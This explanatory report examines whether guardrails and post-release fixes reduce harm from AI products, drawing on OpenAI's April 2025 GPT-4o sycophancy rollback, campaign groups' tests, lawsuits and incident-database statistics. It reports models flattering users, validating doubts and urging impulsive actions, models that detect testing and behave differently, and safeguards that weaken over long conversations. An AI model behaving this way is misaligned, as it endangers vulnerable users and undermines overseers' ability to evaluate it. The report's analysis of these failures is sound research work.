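# Do guardrails and later fixes reduce the harm done by deployed AI products?

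## How AI products are fixed after release, and what harm is left

Companies keep changing chatbots, image generators, driverless cars and other AI products after release, often while millions of people are using them. They retrain the models, add filters, switch off features and close accounts. Some of these changes only improve the service, while others are attempts to prevent a repeat of something that hurt people or nearly did. It is hard to find out whether the changes reduce harm, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

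Companies test their products before release, but most of this testing happens in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and some models detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. Some faults therefore appear only "post-deployment", by which Rao and colleagues mean the period after a system goes into at least partial operation.

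A guardrail here is any measure meant to stop a product from producing harmful output or acting harmfully, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering out a bad reply before the user sees it. A post-deployment fix is a change that a company makes after release to reduce harm. A filter added after release is both, but restoring last month's model is a fix that adds no new guardrail.

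Residual harm is the harm a product still does, or helps others do, with its safeguards in place. The term adapts an older one from computer security, "residual risk", which NIST's glossary defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Residual harm is harm that actually happens to people, while residual risk is a forecast.

### The kinds of fix

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The options range from blocking particular users and limiting how many outputs a model can produce in an hour, through restricting features or uses, to taking the model off the market. The list was written with catastrophes in mind, but companies now use several of the same tools against everyday harm. The paper's main caveat, that the tools work only while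 the developer controls access to the model, still applies. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run their own copies, and restrictions on those copies are largely unenforceable.

The most fundamental change is to retrain the default model, the one people use unless they choose another. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this on October 3, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts worked on the update, which aimed to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support.

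A filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside blocklists from outside organisations for catching child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT also uses classifiers to identify replies that go against the model's safety training, which the system then blocks automatically. Some still get through, and OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had at times underestimated how serious a piece of content was. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more bad replies but also blocks more harmless ones.

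Routing sends a risky message to a different model from the one the user picked. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon route conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. Such a model spends longer working through the context before it answers, and in OpenAI's tests it followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch happens message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch depends on the system detecting signs of distress in a message; otherwise, the user's chosen model answers as usual.

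Age checks and parental controls apply different rules to different users. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with tighter rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. Users are placed in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI concedes that its automated systems can make mistakes (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, 2026), and a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult may get the adult product.

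Closing accounts is the bluntest measure against deliberate misuse. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude chatbot, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition of its transparency page gave 1.45 million for the previous half-year. More misuse, better detection or a larger number of users could each have produced this nearly eightfold rise. The totals alone cannot separate these causes, so they do not show how much harm or protection changed.

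A company can also withdraw a feature or a whole product. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) recounts how one operator suspended an eating-disorder support chatbot after users reported that it had repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. Withdrawing a product immediately ends the harm it was doing, but also any good.

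Outsiders see only part of this activity. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, reviewed 9,705 entries in three public collections of AI incidents, using one news article for each, and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. Restricting a system or feature, lawsuits and flat denial were each common enough to get their own category. Retraining and engineering fixes, however, mostly stay in companies' internal records. The study also relies on reported responses, so it doesn't show whether a company did what it announced or whether the measure worked.

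### The April 2025 rollback

The remaining kind of fix is to roll back an update, restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the best-known example, which lasted less than a week.

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's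 single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through flattery.

The new version did well in most checks before release, including automated tests and an A/B test, where a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares the results. Users in the A/B test liked it, and they were more likely to come back daily, according to employees who spoke to the *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results.

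OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained. When one jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the plan had potential. More seriously, by OpenAI's description, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. As a quick patch, late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

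This was a fast repair of that one update, but the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully dealing with sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. When some users complained that it was cold, OpenAI partly relaxed the fix by letting people choose a friendlier personality.

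Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. The total is not broken down by model version, so it cannot be used to work out how much harm the rollback prevented.

### From a bad reply to an injury

For a sycophantic reply to injure someone, three things must happen. The model must return an undesired response, meaning one that breaks the developer's own written standard, whether or not it hurts anyone. The user must then act on it, for example by stopping a medicine or cutting off a relative, and that action must injure somebody. The sequence can stop at any step. Harm can also build up without any single glaring reply, which is why *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* recommends looking at whole conversations.

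Most published figures measure only changes in a product's replies. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a fall of 65% to 80% in replies that fell short of the company's own standard. A company can examine the replies in its own systems but usually can't know what the user did next.

A randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain provides some evidence on the second link, from reply to action. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing personal matters such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). So people may often act on what a chatbot tells them. But this was mostly ordinary advice to a cross-section of the public, and the share of people in a crisis who would follow dangerous advice could be higher or lower.

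The evidence on actual injuries consists largely of individual accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, 95 from the people affected and 90 from others, such as parents, siblings and partners. Such reports can show what kinds of harm people describe, but not how common those harms are, because nobody knows how many users the reports came from. Causes are also hard to establish, even in the most serious cases. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* mentions two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive chatbot use, but cautions that the accounts do not prove that the chatbots caused them.

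The percentage by which a fix reduces undesired responses can be very different from the percentage by which it reduces injuries. Suppose a chatbot returns 1,000 undesired responses a week, of which 100 are severe and cause all the injuries. Removing 650 of the mild responses would cut undesired responses by 65% but prevent no injuries, while removing only the severe ones would cut undesired responses by 10% and prevent every injury.

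### Exposure, harm rate and reporting

Suppose, though, that somebody could count the harm directly. The count would still mix several things together. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate them with ideas from epidemiology. They define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which one might measure in conversations, users or miles driven. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure, for example harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm and which somebody recorded, often in a public incident database built from news reports. Two equations connect these quantities:

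total harm = exposure × harm rate

recorded incidents = total harm × share of harm that gets reported

In a made-up example, a fix cuts the harm rate by 65% while use of the product triples and the share of harm that gets reported doubles.

| | Before the fix | After the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | ×3 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 20 | 7 | −65% |
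| Total harm | 20,000 | 21,000 | +5% |
| Share reported | 1% | 2% | ×2 |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 420 | +110% |

If harm per conversation falls by 65% but the number of conversations triples, total harm rises by 5% (0.35 × 3 = 1.05). If the share of incidents that are recorded also doubles, recorded incidents rise to 2.1 times their earlier level (1.05 × 2 = 2.10). The company can then truthfully announce that its product is 65% safer per conversation, even though slightly more people are being harmed and a newspaper that counts recorded incidents will report that they have more than doubled.

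If use grows by a factor of *g*, total harm falls only if the harm rate drops by more than 1 − 1/*g*. The rate has to drop by more than half when use doubles and by more than two thirds when use triples, which is why the 65% drop in the table is not quite enough.

The fixes act on different parts of the first equation. Retraining, filters and routing are meant to lower the harm rate. Closing accounts and withdrawing a product reduce exposure to that product, but people may switch to a competitor's product for the same use (displacement).

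A harm rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. If a chatbot gives 10 harmful replies a month to people in distress, out of a million conversations of all kinds, its rate is 1 per 100,000. If students then add two million conversations about homework, the rate drops to about 0.33 per 100,000, even though people in distress still receive 10 harmful replies. The rate would stay the same if only conversations with people in distress were counted.

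Working backwards from recorded incidents is harder still, because their number depends on the harm rate, the amount of use and the share of cases reported, all of which are unknown. The 110% rise in the table came from a product that had become much safer per conversation. The same rise would appear if use grew by a factor of 2.1 while the harm rate and reported share stayed the same, or if journalists reported 2.1 times as many of the cases and nothing about the product or its use changed.

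## Three answers to whether the fixes are working

People who follow the same products disagree about whether the fixes help, because a count of incidents does not measure how much harm there is. Developers such as OpenAI argue that the fixes help. Campaign groups, bereaved families and state attorneys general argue that the fixes fall short of what companies promised. Researchers who study incident records and monitoring think nobody can tell yet, because the necessary data are missing.

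### The developers' case: release, measure, correct

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, to arrive in a sudden leap. The company therefore treated its early systems with outsized caution, and at first held back the text generator GPT‑2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers can learn how to make the next system safe from the way people use the current one.

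After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most, and that it had found limitations in the existing tests. The sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 fits the company's argument. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, called the checks before that release "fairly extensive", with something like hundreds of signals to look at, yet they didn't stop the fault. Willison (2025), an independent programmer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the fuller one to a good outage postmortem, the analysis engineers write after a service fails. Both comments support the idea that some faults escape careful testing and that a developer can trace them afterwards, but neither writer claims that harm is falling.

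OpenAI's work on mental health shows how the correction is supposed to happen. OpenAI says it maps the kinds of harm that might occur, measures them with tests and real conversations, asks outside clinicians to review its definitions, retrains the model or changes the product, and then measures again. The definitions go into detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies to a person in distress. OpenAI uses these guides both to train the model and to grade it, so a mistake in a guide could affect both, and the outside review is meant to catch such mistakes.

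Long conversations are an example of the loop repeating over several rounds. In 2025 OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. By October 2025 the company had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which warning signs are spread across separate conversations and each looks harmless alone. A specially trained model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The company reports that ChatGPT gave more safe replies with the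 notes in its own tests of hard cases, and that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

OpenAI uses several measures together, so that all of them would have to fail before somebody came to harm. It doesn't claim that any one of them is enough. It also stresses that dangerous conversations are a tiny part of ChatGPT use, calling them "uncommon, but critically important to get right".

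The developers make a strong case that they have fixed particular faults, but a weaker one that their products are becoming safer over time. OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and methods keep changing, so later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A company that keeps improving its methods of measurement may well be making its product safer too, but it may not have a continuous record of that improvement.

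### The critics' case: promised safeguards fail when somebody tries them

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tests chatbots by having researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers. After one such test in 2025, the group's head, Imran Ahmed, told reporters that ChatGPT's guardrails were barely there, "if anything, a fig leaf" (PBS). The group's petition page, *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it*, calls on OpenAI to "stop pretending ChatGPT is safe – and fix it".

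That October, CCDH said that GPT‑5 gave more harmful replies than GPT‑4o, the model it replaced, and blamed a change in the guardrails, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The earlier system relied on refusing dangerous requests, while the newer approach, "safe completion", refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest with caution. CCDH considers this less effective at preventing unsafe replies. If CCDH is right, the change left users worse off.

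In November 2026 the group tested specific promises OpenAI had made about children, including alerts to parents. The group found that the alerts almost never came when a simulated child was in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). It said the stakes were too high for safeguards to fail even once.

Common Sense Media, which advises families on digital media, reached a more mixed verdict on ChatGPT for Teens. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play as intended, but that parental alerts and support for teenagers in crisis did not work properly. The group feared that the product "could give parents false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work". This harm is separate from that of a bad reply, because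 parents who expect an alert may watch their child less closely. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

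Bereaved families and other plaintiffs complain instead that the fixes come after the injuries. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven lawsuits from early November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of wrongful death and of releasing GPT‑4o with inadequate safety, among other claims. The plaintiffs want ChatGPT to end any conversation about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Nearly four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user might need support. This partly meets the second demand, but it came too late for the bereaved families and protects only people who have named a contact. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits prompted the feature.

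The state attorneys general focus on what OpenAI told the public. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by answering OpenAI's web page on parental controls with "Not so." Florida is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. By mid-October at least eight other states were suing, accusing OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). Oregon sued in November, and its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harming children and "has failed to meaningfully fix their dangerous platform" (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026)). The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion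 in damages (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

The number of users strengthens all these complaints. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a failure that hurts only one user in a million each week would still hurt about 900 people a week. A developer and a prosecutor could disagree about whether such a failure is rare or common without either being wrong.

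The critics rely on different kinds of evidence. When a company promises an alert and a tester never receives it, the test is direct evidence of whether the company keeps its promise, however many real teenagers were in danger. Conversations scripted by researchers are weaker evidence of how often real teenagers get dangerous replies. The lawsuits contain allegations that courts have yet to decide, and OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

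### The researchers' case: the data for a trend are missing

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that public collections of incidents cannot measure risk, meaning likelihood and severity taken together. It gives the familiar reason that nobody knows the exposure or the share of incidents reported. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, and Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, who leads work on a widely used catalogue of AI risks, co-wrote the paper, and both have good reason to want these collections to be useful.

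They tried to work around the problem with a statistical method that corrects the counts for late reporting, divides them by an estimate of exposure and adjusts for media attention. They tested it on driverless cars in California, where companies must by law report collisions and miles driven. The phases of risk they derived from news-based records matched those from the official records hardly better than chance. They concluded that no such calculation is adequate by itself, and proposed that panels of experts use theirs as one input.

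The panels would place each type of harm in one of six phases, much as health agencies do with an epidemic, rather than give a precise rate. A harm might be expanding rapidly, for instance, or "endemic" (persisting at a steady level) and either mitigated or unmitigated. The paper's trial on deepfakes shows how much would be left to judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the recent period counted as "endemic mitigated". The main text calls it "endemic unmitigated" instead, because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. The numbers were the same under both labels, so the choice depended on a judgement about whether any remedy had worked, which is what the label was supposed to tell people.

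Abraham and colleagues also worry about the verdicts that others give instead. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a "study". The researchers take this as a sign of how badly the public wants such verdicts. They expect that, without a great effort to add context, incident reports will persuade people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

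Rao and colleagues at NIST describe a wider shortage. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The publication mostly summarizes the workshops and papers, so it is better evidence of what specialists find difficult than of how much harm occurs. Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring and that it is often unclear what to measure. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

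Some obstacles would remain even if every company were willing to help. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may not know how people use it unless that firm monitors its use and reports back. Activity logs may contain personal data that the firm cannot legally share without consent. Competition also makes companies less eager to spend money on oversight or share information with others.

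The researchers' caution applies equally to claims that things are getting better and claims that they are getting worse. Whatever the national trend, it is still possible to know that a specific safeguard, such as a parental alert, is broken. Abraham and colleagues write that decisions about whether to intervene "cannot wait for perfect data", which is why they want the panels.

### Where the answers are compatible

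Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are counting different things. OpenAI's main figures are rates of bad replies, while the families and the states are talking about people who were harmed. As in the worked example above, both could be right about the same product in the same year.

When testers find that a safeguard often fails, they learn how it performs now but not whether it has improved, since it may have failed even more often a year ago. Florida's deception claim likewise concerns whether OpenAI delivered what it advertised, and a product could be getting safer every month while still falling short of its advertising.

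Dates also cause some confusion. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, all the allegations in the October lawsuits may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI can therefore point to a newer product without disputing what happened with the older one. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, which is a factual dispute.

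In October 2025, CCDH and OpenAI appeared to disagree about GPT‑5. CCDH said that it was worse than GPT‑4o, and later that month OpenAI said that it was better. OpenAI was describing the version that became the default on October 3. CCDH published on October 14, so unless it tested the model between those dates, the two were describing different versions of GPT‑5.

### What standard should a product meet?

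Even perfect data would not settle other differences, because they concern how much harm is acceptable. CCDH's "even once" standard sets the limit on harm at zero. No current chatbot could guarantee that, because its answers are not fully predictable, so the demand makes more sense as a condition for offering a product to children at all. Common Sense Media takes a similar position that is easier to satisfy, which is that a product should be for adults only until there is a version that suits teenagers.

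OpenAI defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which balances benefits against harms. It says a future model's risks might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits", and that it might then test the model in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. Florida's complaint quotes the same definition as an example of the marketing that led people to trust ChatGPT. A parent who reads that safety is "core" to a company's mission probably doesn't take that to mean accepting some harm in exchange for usefulness.

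Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to where the company puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the document inclines OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under the opposite rule, a developer would have to show that a product is safe enough before releasing it. If some faults could be found only through real use, that would be a reason to release the product to a few users first.

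People also disagree about whether help should offset harm. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to support people who are struggling. If a conversation persuades someone to call a friend instead of taking an overdose, no database records it and no one sues over it. Ending every conversation about self-harm, as the plaintiffs demand, would prevent some terrible replies but also cut off some of these helpful conversations. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how many there are of each, which nobody has established.

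Even a complete count would not settle whether benefits to some people can offset harm to others, and the people who benefit are mostly not the people who are hurt. Someone who uses ChatGPT to understand a hospital bill does benefit, but it is hard to see why that should weaken a family's claim over a child's death. It seems more reasonable to weigh harm against help within the same group, such as teenagers in distress, than against everything that 900 million people do with the product. A group like CCDH could still reply that helping one child does not entitle a company to endanger another.

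### The questions of fact

Evidence cannot settle those differences of value, but it could narrow the rest of the dispute. Seven questions matter most:

1. **Do recorded incidents show how much harm there is?** The critics lean heavily on individual cases. Abraham and colleagues doubt that a collection of cases can reveal a trend.
2. **Do developers' figures agree with outside tests?** OpenAI reports large improvements in some of the same areas where CCDH and Common Sense Media report failures.
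3. **Is harm falling in total, or only per use?** A lower rate would support the developers' account of their fixes without answering the complaint about scale.
4. **How can anyone measure harm while models and users change?** OpenAI's loop depends on measuring again after each fix, and its own warning about comparability puts that step in doubt.
5. **Do guardrails hold against people trying to break them?** OpenAI relies on several layers of defence, while CCDH says that simple tricks doubled the share of harmful replies.
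6. **When harm falls after a fix, did the fix cause it?** The users, the way they use the product or the amount of press attention may have changed in the same months.
7. **What must companies report, and would it settle the question?** The researchers' doubts rest on missing data, some of which companies already hold and a law could oblige them to disclose.

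## Do recorded incidents show how much harm there is?

The number of publicly recorded AI incidents has risen steeply, but the share of incidents that collectors find almost certainly doesn't stay about the same from year to year. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that AI is doing more harm, though journalists often cite it as a sign of that.

### How the collections work

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, review reports from the public and experts, decide whether AI played a large enough part, and merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. By October 2025 they had compiled 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. This method produces better records than an automated one, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It is also slower, and it favours English-language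 media and highly visible cases.

A yearly total counts each incident once, however much harm it did. New entries in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), a regular bulletin by one of the editors, include a deepfake fraud that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor, and a cat that a driverless Waymo car reportedly ran over. A single entry covers the sexualised pictures of real people that the chatbot Grok began producing in late December 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports an estimate that Grok was making 6,700 of them an hour.

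The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to classify AI incidents. Its monitor starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles fall into a different category, the event moves to that category.

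The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI led, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The hazard category is very broad. In May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a planned trial of self-driving buses in Japan, the unveiling of a Turkish military vehicle and a United Nations adviser's warning at a conference. None of these had hurt anyone. The monitor's total of about 14,783 incidents and hazards is therefore much larger than the number of harmful events in it.

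MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label each one by type of risk, severity and whether somebody caused the harm on purpose. About half the incidents are labeled "intentional", and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that some labels are probably wrong and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. The labels make the AIID easier to search, but the tracker still leaves out incidents that nobody submitted.

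### The totals up to 2026

The AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI. It recorded 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months.

For the rest of 2026, the best available figures are the AIID's quarterly lists of new entries. The editors added 109 incidents from February to April and 148 from May to July, an increase of more than a third. But Atherton warns against reading the clusters in the later batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time, and found a group of incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan news sources and fact-checking services in the previous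 quarter.

Of the first 122 incidents in the May to July batch, only 41 happened in those three months. Another 37 happened in 2025, so the total for 2025 was still growing months after the year ended.

| Who counted | Period | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, from the AIID | 2024 | 233 | Harm and near-harm |
| Stanford HAI, from the AIID | 2025 | 362 | Harm and near-harm |
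| Atherton | February–April 2026 | 109 | Entries added, whatever the date of the event |
| Atherton | May–July 2026 | 148 | Entries added, whatever the date of the event |
| Stanford HAI, from the OECD monitor | January 2026 | 435 | Harm only |

A survey of business leaders that doesn't depend on journalists, run by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, gives a different picture. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and relied on companies to admit incidents. It would also miss most scams against the public, which make up a large part of the AIID, so it can't be used to correct the AIID's totals.

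### Why sources disagree about the same year

TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI. The totals probably differ because the two counted at different times. Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing, so a new count for 2025 made next year will probably be higher.

The gap between the AIID and the OECD is much wider. The OECD's monitor was finding almost as many incidents in a month as the AIID had for all of 2025. Definitions can't explain this, because the AIID also counts events that nearly caused harm, while the link behind Stanford HAI's chart of the OECD data leaves out hazards. Most of the gap must come from how the two projects search, since the OECD's software scans the world's news in many languages and will find far more than the AIID's few editors can.

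Some of the OECD's extra incidents are probably duplicates. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a family sues a company months after a death, news of the lawsuit may create a second incident. Events that journalists return to most often are the most likely to appear twice. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, which should catch some of these repeats.

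Changes in method make it even harder to compare years. The OECD switched to its current language models in November 2024 and has been re-sorting older events to match. Its description of the method gives the daily yield as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another. The security firm RockCyber, citing a study of the AIID, says that a dip in the database's 2022 figures came from limits on collection rather than a fall in incidents.

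### Which kinds of incident are rising

Totals combine scams, car crashes and invented legal citations, so a trend within one type of harm might be more informative. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's events into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking share, and others come and go.

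A theme's share of incidents can shrink even as the number of incidents in it grows. If a theme accounts for 20 of 100 incidents one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share halves while its count rises by half. The OECD's finding is about where media attention is going, so a theme's declining share does not mean that someone has fixed the problem.

Booth used MIT's labels to count the AIID incidents of each type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusions, rose. Reports of malicious use grew most, to eight times their 2022 level, mainly because of scams and disinformation. It is hard to tell whether the falls show that safeguards work. AI-generated misinformation may have become less common, or it may have become so common that it no longer makes the news. Atherton told Booth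 that present harms risked becoming "part of the background noise".

The OECD has also measured incidents as a share of all AI news. It says on its website that this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. In a conference presentation, OECD staff described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. Both accounts count against the impression that AI news is increasingly about disasters. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the amount of AI news is a poor proxy for the amount of AI use. A month with more news about AI stocks would lower the share without making any product safer.

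### A test against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues tested how closely the AIID's driverless-car incidents tracked the collision reports that companies must file with California within ten days. They treated the state's reports as the closest available record of the truth. They compared 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles, dated from July 2014 to February 2025, with 793 of the state's reports. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports.

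They first checked whether months with many AIID incidents were also months with many collisions. The correlation between two series is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship between them. Here it was 0.123, so the state's numbers account for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the AIID's. Since journalists may take weeks to report a collision, they also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind, was 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation.

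Next they sorted each month of both series into their six phases of risk. The AIID and the state's reports gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some matches would occur even if the labels had nothing to do with each other, and from how often each label appeared the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement goes beyond chance, as a fraction of the furthest it could go:

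kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance would give 0.

The researchers also used an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the level of a series. It found five in the state's collisions and three in the AIID's incidents, and only two of these fell in the same month.

One of the missing changes followed the most drastic fix available to an operator, suspending operations. Cruise did this after one of its driverless taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her in October 2023. Its collisions in the state's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. That small rise could easily be chance. Either way, someone using only the AIID would not have known that Cruise's collisions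 had almost stopped.

The same problem appeared when the researchers looked at 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents, such as fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. They expected eight of these events to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after three of them and rose after four. None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect.

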